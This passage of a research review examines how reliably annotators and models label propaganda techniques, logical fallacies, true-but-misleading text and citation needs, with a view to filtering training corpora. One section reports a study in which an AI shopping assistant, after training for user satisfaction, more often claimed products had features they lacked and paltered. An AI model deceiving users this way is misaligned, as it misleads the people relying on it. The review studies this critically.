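Sahitaj and colleagues gave three annotators 355 tweets about Russia's war against Ukraine, all of which earlier annotators had classified as propaganda. For each tweet, the annotators chose the most important of 14 techniques. All three chose the same one for only 7.6% of the tweets. With three broad groups of techniques to choose from, they were unanimous on 28%, and alpha was still only 0.21. Agreement was low partly because many tweets combined several techniques and the annotators had to rank them.

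In a second round, annotators saw phrases that a language model had marked and the technique it had assigned to each. Alpha rose to 0.59 for single techniques and 0.61 for the broad groups, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds. The annotators may have agreed more because they followed the same suggestions, so the rise does not prove that the labels became more accurate. The researchers hid the model's choice for the whole tweet, but it was often easy to guess. Among tweets with at least three marked phrases, it matched the label of the first phrase 77% of the time. The annotators' majority choice agreed with the hidden label at a kappa of 0.84. The second round also had a different selection of tweets and a replacement for the most experienced annotator, and Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have saved some of the time.

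Stähelin and colleagues tried to label the intent behind tweets, using 17 detailed labels grouped under broad aims such as "Shift Blame and Justify Aggression". Intent is closer than wording to what most philosophers mean by manipulation. The annotators reached an alpha of 0.31, often because several intents were plausible for the same tweet. In one case, seven votes split two, two and three among three aims. The researchers contrast this alpha with 0.59 for technique labels and conclude that intent is harder to label consistently. But the 0.59 matches the result Sahitaj and colleagues obtained with a model's suggestions. Without suggestions, annotators of similar tweets reached only 0.12, so it is unclear whether intent is harder to label than technique.

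In the study by Andrushko and colleagues, however, two annotators agreed little on loaded language in 200 Ukrainian memes, with a kappa of 0.15. Kappa was 0.34 for name calling, 0.51 for smears and 0.78 for whether a meme used any technique at all. The researchers attribute the low figure for loaded language to its rarity in their memes, which can depress kappa. Their measure also counts a technique that one annotator overlooked as a disagreement, whereas Stefanovitch and Piskorski excluded such cases from their comparison. Annotators can therefore find loaded language easy to name once they have both noticed it, but hard to notice consistently.

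The 0.63 for Indian news is higher than the other figures, but it is an F1 score with no correction for chance. Afroz and colleagues calculated it on 20 articles containing 46 marked phrases, out of a dataset of 1,266 articles and 3,922 phrases. They deliberately included ambiguous articles, which probably lowered the score. But they also repeated the training and refined the guidelines until agreement was satisfactory, so the score measures agreement after long preparation.

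### Propaganda that annotators agree with

In preliminary experiments for the PTC, Da San Martino and colleagues noticed that ordinary annotators were unlikely to recognise even clear propaganda when it expressed their own beliefs. This was another reason they hired professionals and asked them to mark specific techniques rather than judge whether an article was propaganda. The researchers do not say how many people they tested, which texts they used or how large the effect was, so the observation is informal.

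Annotators' political views plausibly affect what they recognise as propaganda, and researchers have taken this possibility seriously. Sahitaj and colleagues cite a study of Ukraine by Aaron Erlich and Calvin Garner that linked pro-Russian bias to a reduced ability to identify propaganda. Afroz and colleagues argue that readers may see propaganda they agree with as neutral or factual, and recruited nine annotators with different ideological positions. However, they report only the average agreement over all pairs of annotators, which would conceal a tendency for supporters of one party to overlook the same slogans.

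Professional training and narrow questions, such as "Is this phrase name calling?", may each reduce the problem, but none of these campaigns tested either idea directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same articles to annotators with opposing politics and checking whether each group marks fewer techniques in articles from its own side. They could also compare matched texts, such as two speeches that use the same rhetoric for opposite causes.

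If most annotators share a political leaning and miss propaganda that agrees with it, a classifier trained on their labels would flag the other side's rhetoric more often and leave more of their own side's in the corpus. This bias would remain over millions of documents, while random errors tend to cancel out.

### What consolidation can repair

Discussion works best when one annotator has noticed something the other would accept on a second look. It can also resolve confusion between similar labels and correct a misreading of the guidelines. Bassi and colleagues measured an improvement in kappa against their expert, which is the best evidence that these corrections usually improve the labels.

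Meetings about one article at a time do not catch inconsistencies between articles. In the SemEval-2023 campaign, annotators labelled words for "fascists" as loaded language in Italian, name calling in Polish and repetition in Russian. The organisers therefore added a second step, in which consolidators looked through lists of similar phrases from the whole corpus. To measure the effect of this step, Stefanovitch and Piskorski used a language model to find marked phrases with similar meanings and calculated how often they had the same label. Among the four most active consolidators, this share rose only from 0.567 to 0.574. For phrases handled by the same consolidator, the average rose more, from 0.61 to 0.64.

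These numbers are approximate because 47% of the pairs in a manual check of 502 possible inconsistencies flagged by the method had unrelated meanings. Still, much of the dataset's apparent consistency comes from its two most common labels, loaded language and name calling. When the researchers left these out, the share before the second step fell from 0.567 to 0.323.

Consolidation does not add a technique that every annotator missed, unless the discussion happens to bring it up. It cannot remove a bias that all the participants share, and it may give too much weight to the most confident speaker. Comparing annotators with the final labels does not expose these problems, because the annotators helped decide those labels. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) reports alphas of 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56 between three annotators and the consolidated labels. *ProBel* (2026) reports gammas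 of 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English, also against consolidated labels. A better test would be to have two separate teams annotate and consolidate the same articles, and then to compare the teams' final labels. The two PTC teams worked on different articles, so their results cannot be compared in this way.

Even if two such teams agreed perfectly, this would only show that people can apply the definitions consistently. Andrushko and colleagues use labels from propaganda research, including "No Propaganda" for memes without any technique, but state that they do not assume the other memes are propaganda. They regard those memes as a form of grassroots resilience in wartime. To find out whether the labels measure manipulation, researchers would need evidence about authors' intentions or readers' beliefs, which none of these annotation campaigns collected.

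## How far people agree on logical fallacies

To label a passage a fallacy is to claim that its inference fails. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines an argument as a conclusion with premises meant to establish it, and a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail the conclusion. By this definition, "Paris is the capital of England" is false but not fallacious, because it is not an argument. "Think of the poor children!" is a fallacy only when used as a premise, as in "Think of the poor children, and vote for me". The definition also excludes slogans and repetition, although *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions* (Sahai, Balalau and Horincar, 2021) counts 12 of the 18 techniques in the PTC as fallacies.

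Writers often leave a premise or the conclusion unstated, so an annotator must reconstruct the argument before judging it. Some readers of "Are you for America? Vote for me!" will supply the missing thought that everyone else is against America and see a false dilemma, but others will not.

### One sentence, two readings

Consider an invented remark:

> Dr Osei says the well water is safe, so we can drink it.

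The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton analysed such remarks as instances of schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday inference. In the scheme for expert opinion, as Sahai and colleagues give it, if E is an expert in domain D and asserts a claim A within D, then A may plausibly be taken to be true. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which for this one include whether E is personally reliable and whether E's assertion rests on evidence.

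The remark is reasonable testimony if Osei is a water chemist who tested the well last week, but a fallacious appeal to authority if Osei is a dentist who has never seen it. The annotator can't tell from the sentence which is the case.

Knowing the facts would still not settle the label, because datasets define this fallacy differently. Helwe and colleagues apply it when the authority's expertise is irrelevant or questionable. *CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) applies it when someone insists that a claim is true simply because a real expert said so, and its example cites Richard Dawkins on evolution. Under that definition, even an argument that relies on the chemist's word could be labelled a fallacy.

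### The main datasets

Searching ordinary text for fallacies is slow, so several projects had people write them or point them out. *Argotario* (2017) presents a game in which one player writes an argument with an intended fallacy and others guess which fallacy it is. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (2022) introduced the collections LOGIC, mostly from quiz websites, and LogicClimate, from news articles about climate change. Sahai and colleagues searched Reddit for replies that accused someone of a named fallacy, then asked crowdworkers whether the accusation was right. Goffredo, Haddadan and colleagues labelled fallacies in 31 debates from US presidential campaigns for *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates* (2022).

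To build CoCoLoFa, Yeh and colleagues paid 143 crowdworkers to write comments on news articles. Most tasks required the comment to contain an assigned fallacy, and GPT-4 offered suggestions. Helwe and colleagues took 200 texts from earlier datasets and relabelled them from scratch.

| Dataset | Size | Fallacy types | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 1,338 short texts, 429 without a fallacy | 5 | None reported |
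| LOGIC | 2,449 examples, all fallacious | 13 | Annotators reconciled differences |
| LogicClimate | 1,079 examples, all fallacious | 13 | Annotators reconciled differences |
| Reddit | 3,358 comments, 1,650 without a fallacy | 8 | Kappa 0.38 to 0.64, by type |
| US election debates | 1,628 fallacious arguments | 6 | Alpha 0.46 to 0.60 |
| CoCoLoFa | 7,706 comments, 3,130 without a fallacy | 8 | Average kappa 0.47 between two experts |
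| MAFALDA | 200 texts, 63 without a fallacy | 23 | Five researchers settled labels in discussion |

The Reddit annotators had an easier task than the others, since they checked each comment for one named fallacy. Their kappa was still only 0.38 for hasty generalization (drawing a conclusion from a sample that is too small or unrepresentative). The two experts who checked CoCoLoFa, both with doctorates in linguistics, reached a kappa of 0.74 on appeals to worse problems ("why worry about littering when there is global warming?") but 0.21 on hasty generalization. When these experts labelled a sample of the Reddit comments, their kappa for hasty generalization was −0.03, no better than chance.

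The experts disagreed mostly about whether a comment contained a fallacy, and less often about which one. Similarly, annotators of propaganda techniques marked different phrases but gave them the same labels. One CoCoLoFa commenter on abortion law wrote that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because "That's what democracy is about." Both experts saw an appeal to authority in the comment, but one considered the appeal legitimate.

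Naturally occurring texts are a better guide to how the labels would work on web pages. In *The Search for Agreement on Logical Fallacy Annotation of an Infodemic*, Bonial, Blodgett and colleagues (2022) had two trained linguists apply Argotario's five labels to every sentence of 26 documents about Covid-19. Alpha was 0.47 for whether a sentence contained a fallacy and 0.51 for the type of fallacy when both linguists had found one. For general news, the genre closest to what a propaganda filter would target, alpha for whether a sentence contained a fallacy was only 0.23.

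Discussing their disagreements did not clearly help the linguists agree. On the next two documents, alpha for presence rose from 0.46 to 0.51, while alpha for type fell from 0.54 to 0.31. Those documents had only 44 sentences, and the linguists found them unusually hard. They also reported that hasty generalization had become a catch-all for outlandish claims, and that a single emotive word could justify "appeal to emotion", so both labels could often apply to the same sentence.

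### Scoring with several right answers

Helwe and colleagues conclude that some of this disagreement is legitimate and that a benchmark should allow for it. They merged the labels of earlier datasets into a three-level taxonomy. The top level records only whether a text is fallacious. The middle level follows Aristotle in separating fallacies of emotion, logic and credibility, and the bottom level has 23 specific types. A marked span can have more than one acceptable label, as 65 of the 203 spans do.

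A predicted span gets credit only if its label is one of the acceptable labels for the reference span it overlaps. Partial overlaps get partial credit, as in other span scoring. The metric takes the best match for each span and averages these scores. If "no fallacy" is also an acceptable answer for a reference span, failing to predict the span does not lower recall.

Here is a small invented text, adapted in part from one of their examples:

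> My candidate won the last New Hampshire primary. He will therefore win the next one. Turnout was low last time. His rival is a crook, so her tax plan must be wrong.

Suppose that the reference marks the first two sentences as either false causality or causal oversimplification, and the last as abusive ad hominem (attacking a person instead of the argument). A model labels the second sentence false causality and the third hasty generalization. Treating all four sentences as equally long:

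- Precision is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, because the first prediction lies wholly inside a reference span and has an acceptable label, while the second matches nothing.
- Recall is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, because the model covered half of the first reference span and missed the other.
- F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33.

If the reference had accepted only causal oversimplification, the model would have scored zero for an equally defensible answer.

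Even with this allowance, people score poorly. Four volunteers who labelled 20 of the texts had an average F1 of 0.186 on specific types, and some needed up to four hours. When the researchers used one volunteer's labels as the reference, the others averaged at most 0.144. The volunteers scored 0.749 on the simpler question of whether there was a fallacy, but random labels score 0.435 on the full benchmark. GPT-3.5, the best model tested in 2023, scored 0.138 on specific types. That model is long out of date, but human scores are so low that the benchmark has little room to measure a better one.

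Appeals to emotion were especially hard for people and models, perhaps because emotional writing is often not fallacious. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies. *ArgBench* (2026) gives examples of newer models making similar mistakes, such as Llama-3.3-70b calling an appeal to emotion a false dilemma.

### From textbook examples to real comments

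Detectors score much higher on the dataset they were trained on than on other text. Yeh and colleagues compared F1 scores for deciding whether a comment is fallacious, and their tests included 500 real comments from the *New York Times* that one of their experts had labelled.

| Detector | CoCoLoFa | Reddit | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on CoCoLoFa | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| BERT trained on Reddit | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
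| GPT-4o without examples | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

BERT is small enough for a developer to run over a whole corpus. In the newspaper scores, only CoCoLoFa's eight fallacies count as correct, and these are probably rarer in real comments, which lowers precision even for an equally good detector. When the researchers also accepted other fallacies the expert had found, GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.61 with a precision of 52%, so nearly half the comments it flagged contained no fallacy the expert recognised.

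Textbook examples are easier partly because they were written to teach. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) notes that LOGIC's sentences have relatively simple syntax for this reason. GPT-4o detected 86% of the fallacies in LOGIC but only 37% of those in LogicClimate, whose sentences come from longer articles. Training on the relevant subject may help. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.73 for naming fallacies in its own climate data, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 in two earlier climate studies, although the three studies used different lists of fallacies.

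Some classifiers also rely on the topic. Sahai and colleagues replaced the 30 words most associated with each fallacy, such as "natural" and "animals" for appeal to nature, with a neutral token. F1 for appeal to nature fell from 69% to 22%, while F1 for appeal to majority fell only from 45% to 42%. A filter that relied on topic as heavily as the appeal to nature classifier would wrongly flag many pages about food and wildlife.

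### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

Walton's work suggests a deeper objection to fallacy labels. Many named fallacies are misuses of legitimate but defeasible kinds of argument, which support a conclusion until someone gives a reason to doubt it. People reasonably rely on experts and generalise from samples, but almost all of this reasoning would be fallacious if a fallacy were any argument whose premises don't guarantee its conclusion. Helwe and colleagues apply a looser standard than their own definition. They accept "you should wear a mask in public transport because otherwise you could get infected" as valid, although the risk of infection does not entail the advice.

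Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested whether detectors can tell proper use of an argument scheme from misuse. They first examined 183 texts that four benchmarks count as non-fallacious, and found only three sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest were mostly other kinds of argument, fragments or off-topic remarks, so the benchmarks' false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how detectors handle sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy.

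The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing sound arguments, one for each fallacious comment. Each kept the comment's topic, scheme and conclusion but answered the relevant critical question. For instance, a comment citing a talk-show host on climate would become one citing a climatologist. The table gives the share of each group that detectors wrongly flagged when asked to name the fallacy, if any. The three large models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

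| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments | Sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Three volunteers checked 72 of the constructed arguments, 56 of them from CoCoLoFa, and by majority vote found 67 sound. ModernBERT flagged 57% of the CoCoLoFa arguments they had approved, so fallacies the constructed arguments really contained explain little of its high flagging rate. CoCoLoFa's definition explains some of it, because a model trained to treat relying on a real expert alone as a fallacy is following its labels when it flags the argument that cites the climatologist.

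As a control, Gemini also wrote arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. ModernBERT gave 85.9% of them the fallacy label for the new scheme and only 0.4% the label of the original fallacy, so it was classifying arguments by type rather than by whether they failed. Human checkers found about a fifth of a sample of these control arguments unsound, but this would not explain why the labels followed the scheme so closely.

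The large models' false-alarm rates depended heavily on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether a comment was fallacious, all three models flagged the constructed arguments less often than CoCoLoFa's own comments, by 8 to 33 percentage points. This ordering makes more sense, because the constructed arguments were written to be sound. A developer who prompts a large model to name the fallacy in a training document should therefore not assume that the response also reliably shows whether the document contains one.

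The small classifier showed the same pattern, but less strongly, on arguments from other sources. It flagged 7 of the 13 sound arguments already in the benchmarks that use a fallacy's scheme, 21 of 110 other genuine arguments, and 5 of 85 texts that were not arguments. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition, includes a task on identifying the schemes of sound arguments. Its organisers chose those arguments because they resemble fallacies, and the classifier flagged 26% of them, compared with 16% of ordinary non-fallacious Reddit comments. A corpus filter that made the same errors would delete many pages that argue properly while keeping pages that assert things without argument.

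### Critical questions as a remedy

One reply to Walton's objection is to keep the fallacy labels but apply them only when an argument fails a critical question. The volunteers who checked the constructed arguments did this with the scheme and its question in front of them, and each also caught six or seven of eight planted fallacies. So people can use the questions when a text contains the answers, as these arguments were designed to.

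Critical questions are harder to answer for existing texts. Sahai and colleagues object that many are unanswerable because nobody in the discussion addressed them, as with Dr Osei's qualifications. The linguists in the Covid-19 study sometimes disagreed about whether an authority was relevant because they knew different things about the person. Some fallacies, including false dilemma, also fit Walton's schemes poorly.

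Another obstacle is the time needed to check each argument. Yeh and colleagues knew that some of their crowdworkers had written sound arguments by mistake, and the experts found 12 "fallacy-like" but valid comments among 237. But Yeh and colleagues decided that working through critical questions for every comment would take too long. Doing so for a pretraining corpus would take far longer, and the answers often lie outside the text being labelled. For example, an annotator may have to read a scientific paper that an argument cites.

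## Labelling text that is true but misleading

A writer can mislead readers by choosing which true statements to include, without making a false statement or committing a fallacy. Researchers use several overlapping terms for this. Paltering is actively using true statements to create a false impression. Cherry-picking means selecting facts that favour one side and leaving out those that favour the other. Missing context is broader and covers any omission that would change the reader's conclusion, whether or not the writer meant to mislead. Misleading framing presents accurate facts with wording, emphasis or images that suggest an interpretation the full facts do not support.

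These invented examples all concern the same school:

| Type | Example | What a labeller must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | Asked whether exam results fell, the head teacher replies that maths results were the best in ten years | Results across all subjects, which fell |
| Cherry-picking | A newsletter lists the three subjects that improved | The seven subjects that declined |
| Missing context | "Our pass rate rose from 70% to 80%" | The exam board lowered the pass mark |
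| Misleading framing | "Struggling school loses yet another teacher" | The teacher retired, and staff turnover is below average |

The texts do not contain the facts in the last column. Da San Martino and colleagues left card stacking out of the PTC because of the same problem. Strictly defined, paltering and cherry-picking also require intent, so a head teacher who has seen only the maths results is not paltering.

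### A true percentage without its base rate

Consider an invented sentence from a local news site:

> Of the older people admitted to Harlow Bay hospital with flu last winter, 60% had been vaccinated.

Suppose this is correct because 30 of the 50 patients had received the vaccine. Many readers will conclude that the vaccine does not work. To check that conclusion, a labeller needs the base rate, here the share of all older residents who were vaccinated. The table shows three possible base rates, assuming the town has 10,000 older residents.

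| Residents vaccinated | Admissions among the vaccinated | Admissions among the unvaccinated | Risk for the vaccinated, relative to the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 of 9,000 (1 in 300) | 20 of 1,000 (1 in 50) | One sixth |
| 60% | 30 of 6,000 (1 in 200) | 20 of 4,000 (1 in 200) | Equal |
| 30% | 30 of 3,000 (1 in 100) | 20 of 7,000 (1 in 350) | 3.5 times as high |

The sentence is badly misleading if 90% of residents were vaccinated, but if 60% were, the reader's conclusion at least fits the figures. The labeller must therefore retrieve the vaccination rate for the same age group, area and winter, and ideally the patients' ages and health too, because frail people may be more likely to get vaccinated and to end up in hospital.

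### How speakers and targets judge paltering

People can recognise paltering when they know the facts. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues gave 100 laypeople definitions of paltering, lying by commission (stating something false) and lying by omission (leaving a false belief uncorrected). Participants then classified nine deceptive acts and got 7.9 right on average, with similar accuracy for all three types. But the descriptions of the acts included the truth, for instance that a car had twice failed to start.

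Paltering also deceived people about as well as lying. In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students played the owners of a plot of land that was worth more for commercial use. Each negotiated with a trained buyer who planned to use it commercially. The buyer either admitted this, claimed to be planning homes, or paltered by saying the firm had only ever developed residential property. Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price they would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The averages for the palter and the lie did not differ significantly.

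Speakers judged paltering much more leniently than the people they misled did. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned the truth. Rogers and colleagues suggest that palterers focus on the truth of their words, while targets focus on the false impression. People writing annotation guidelines have to choose between these perspectives, because an annotator who checks each sentence for accuracy will clear a palter, while one who asks what readers will believe afterward will flag it.

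Two research assistants also classified the buyers' answers in the online negotiations. Their reliability was almost perfect on 50 transcripts that both coded (Cronbach's alpha of 0.99). Their task was unusually easy, because every transcript concerned the same question and they could compare each answer with the buyer's known plans.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say that Gino helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth does not know. The experiments above do not depend on that survey, in which 52% of the executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright.

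### Fact-checkers' middle verdicts

Professional fact-checkers routinely look for omitted facts, so their verdicts are an obvious source of labels. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates a statement "Half True" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. Fact-checkers working with Facebook have used a separate verdict, "Missing context".

PolitiFact's "Half True" label covers more than true statements that mislead. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of an advertisement claiming that Florida's governor, Rick Scott, cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. PolitiFact rated it half true because the causal link was "murkier than the ad lets on". The ad's problem is an unsupported claim as much as an omission.

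Fact-checkers are also least consistent in the middle of their scales. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range. Both had checked only one statement in ten. When the study first circulated, fact-checkers told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that it matched the two scales too rigidly. The *Post* awards up to four "Pinocchios", and PolitiFact's editor said that two Pinocchios could correspond to either "Half True" or "Mostly False".

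*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) reports only one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, but this was after adjusting for minor differences in rating, which are the ones that matter for half-truths. The two results are compatible because fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright but often disagree about how misleading a partly true claim is.

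Several datasets reuse these verdicts. In *Beware of deception*, a model receives a claim and some evidence and must answer true, half-true or false. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines half-truths more narrowly, as factually correct claims that mislead by omitting critical context. Its benchmark contains 15,000 political claims, each linked to individual sentences of evidence and labelled with an inferred intent. The paper argues that ordinary fact-verification systems struggle with half-truths because they only check whether the evidence supports what the claim states.

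Evidence taken from fact-checking articles can reveal the answer. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) found that the evidence in a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims sometimes included the fact-checker's analysis or verdict. A model could score well on such data without identifying what the claim had left out.

### Comparing a text with its source or with other coverage

Other researchers get the missing information from the original source or from other accounts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a news preview (a headline and image) with the article it links to. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) compares several outlets' coverage of one event. *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compares health claims with the scientific papers that people cite for them.

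| Study | Size | Human agreement | Best model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6,000 previews, half of them misleading | Kappa of at least 0.81 | F1 of 0.86 on misleading previews |
| Jaradat and colleagues | 3,346 examples from 82 events | Kept only examples with at least 75% agreement | F1 of 0.89 on whether a statement is important |
| Glockner and colleagues | 184 arguments with 435 reasoning gaps | Alpha of 0.52 on the type of fallacy | Correct type for 32% of gaps |

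Agreement on the news previews was high partly because Li and colleagues kept only those that two large models labelled the same way, which removed many ambiguous cases. Three people then checked the test set. Even on these clear cases, Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, detected only 42% of the misleading previews. A version that reasons before answering detected 71%, but precision fell from 0.89 to 0.69 because the model labelled harmless differences as misleading. The researchers' specially trained model detected 88% with a precision of 0.84. Most of the misleading previews left out some background rather than reframing the whole story.

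To detect cherry-picking, Jaradat and colleagues collect articles about the same event and split them into sentences. A model predicts which statements are important to the event, and the system then looks for important statements missing from each article. To create training data, a faculty member and nine doctoral students read a relatively neutral report and rated the importance of statements from other outlets.

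A small classifier given only the statement reached an F1 of 0.62. Adding 100 words of context from a neutral report raised this to 0.87. Summaries of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as the neutral report, so the method does not need an unbiased source.

The F1 of 0.89 in the table measures how well the best model recognises important statements, not how well it detects cherry-picking. An article may omit an important fact because it is short or because reporters did not yet know it, and the system does not check whether the omission favours one side. Jaradat and colleagues ran the whole system on 2,453 further events and compared each outlet's average number of omissions with published bias ratings. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. This is a weak test of the method because bias ratings also cover other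 things, such as wording, but it provides little evidence that the system finds deliberate selection.

Missci has a more precise standard of comparison because each claim misrepresents a particular paper. One claim, that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19, relied on a study in which chloroquine reduced infection with a different coronavirus in cell cultures. Annotators identified each gap between a claim and its paper, wrote out the false assumption needed to bridge it (for example, that results in cells carry over to patients), and chose one of nine fallacy types. The most common was the fallacy of exclusion, which means ignoring relevant evidence.

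Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a link pointed to a misrepresented paper, with an alpha of 0.73, but less well on the type of fallacy. They also overlooked some gaps: a single annotator found an average of 72.5% of those in the final version. GPT-4, the better of two models tested, named an accepted fallacy type for 32% of gaps, compared with 13% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to as much as 77% when it also received the false assumption in writing. Newer models would probably do better, but the task would still be easier than labelling a web page, because the models receive a summary of the relevant part of the study and do not have to discover what the claim omitted. The scores also do not measure false alarms on accurate claims, because all the claims in the test are inaccurate. A follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024),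 links the fallacies to the papers themselves.

*Latent Causal Void* (2026) retrieves context automatically, which is closer to what a corpus developer would need. In its English data, each short post comes with an average of three mainstream news articles, all from within seven days. But the labels only separate real news from misinformation, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can identify true posts that mislead.

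### Misleading answers from language models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied similar labels to AI assistants' answers. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth. Their four labels are paltering, weasel words (vague phrases such as "many experts say"), empty rhetoric (fluent language without substance) and unverified claims. In one of their 2,400 scenarios, an assistant promotes an investment fund despite having information that it is risky. Saying that the fund has historically "demonstrated strong returns" counts as paltering if the assistant leaves out the risk.

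The language model o3-mini assigned the labels. To validate them, the researchers recruited 1,200 people to judge answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of answer and label.

| Label | Agreement among people (alpha) | Model against the majority (kappa) | Model against the majority (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70% |
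| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83% |

People agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so the majority vote is a weak standard for judging the model. Liang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task, but for paltering a simpler explanation is that participants saw the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the private facts given to the assistant. Without knowing that the fund was risky, they could not reliably tell whether a favourable answer was a palter. The coders in the negotiation study had that kind of information and agreed almost perfectly, although their task was also much narrower.

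The model matched the majority in every case where at least 80% of participants agreed, but the researchers do not report how many such cases there were. In a second study, 300 people saw the model's labels and reasoning, and they agreed with the model 89% to 96% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

The best evidence about training does not depend on these four labels. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b as a shopping assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant had data on each product's features, while the user saw only prices. When the data showed that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, the model claimed the product had it in 12% of cases before RLHF and 68% afterwards. When the data did not specify whether the product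 had the feature, the share rose from 21% to 85%. The model's estimates of the facts changed less than its tendency to state them.

All four kinds of misleading language increased in the shopping test, according to the automatic labels, and paltering increased the most. Paltering also became more strongly associated with bad purchases. The increases were much smaller in the 2,400 broader scenarios, at 8% to 10%. These were small models trained for immediate user satisfaction, so other forms of post-training may have different effects. Both versions of each model had the same pretraining, so the increase came from RLHF and not from misleading web pages.

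### What a scorer can learn from one page

A corpus scorer that reads one page at a time must give the flu sentence the same score whether 30%, 60% or 90% of residents were vaccinated. Better annotators or a larger training set would not solve this, because the correct label depends on the vaccination rate, which is not in the input.

A large model can partly make up for this with facts it learned in training. These may include roughly how many older people in a country get a flu vaccine, though probably not the figure for one town last winter. A small distilled classifier retains far fewer facts, so it would probably learn surface signs instead, such as percentages in articles about vaccines, and then flag honest pages on the same subject.

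Framing can also influence the models meant to detect it. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the framing of Chinese news headlines systematically changed how misleading and how serious four models judged them to be. Supplying the article reduced the bias in the severity judgments by 54% to 80%.

A scorer can make some checks using only the page itself. It can compare a headline with the article below it, as Li and colleagues do, if the page contains both. It can also flag a percentage with no comparison figure, or a health claim that rests on a single study. Flagged pages still need checking, because they may not be misleading.

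A developer could then retrieve outside information only for the flagged pages, by grouping reports of the same event, following citations to the original papers or looking up official statistics. This would take far less work than checking every page, but many pages have no second account to compare with. Comparing coverage also can't reveal a fact that every outlet leaves out.

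## Scoring documents for evidence, hedging and fairness to opponents

A scorer could also reward good habits, such as citing evidence, admitting uncertainty and describing opposing views fairly, instead of looking for faults. These habits leave signs in a text, such as a footnote, the word "probably" or a paragraph that begins "Critics argue". The signs are easier to find than an omitted fact, but a writer can produce them without having the habits.

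### Citing evidence

Most labels for evidence come from Wikipedia, whose policy requires sources for claims that readers are likely to challenge. Editors mark unsourced claims with a "citation needed" tag. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier to distinguish 10,000 sentences with a citation from 10,000 without one, all taken from Wikipedia's highest-rated articles. The labels therefore record where editors put citations and don't measure how good the evidence is.

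The researchers also listed eight reasons for citing, such as a quotation, a statistic or a controversial claim, and five for not citing, such as common knowledge. When crowdworkers chose the reason a sentence needed a citation, their average agreement was 0.63, compared with 0.125 for random choice. Individual editors recognised nearly all the sentences that had citations but also wanted citations for many that had none. Their average F1 for predicting existing citations was 0.766, against 0.904 for the classifier, although some of their extra requests may have been justified.

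*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer et al., 2026) tested newer models on the same task. In English, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt, while models with at most 8 billion parameters reached about 90% after training on the task. In the five languages with the least training data, the best of these trained models averaged about 68%.

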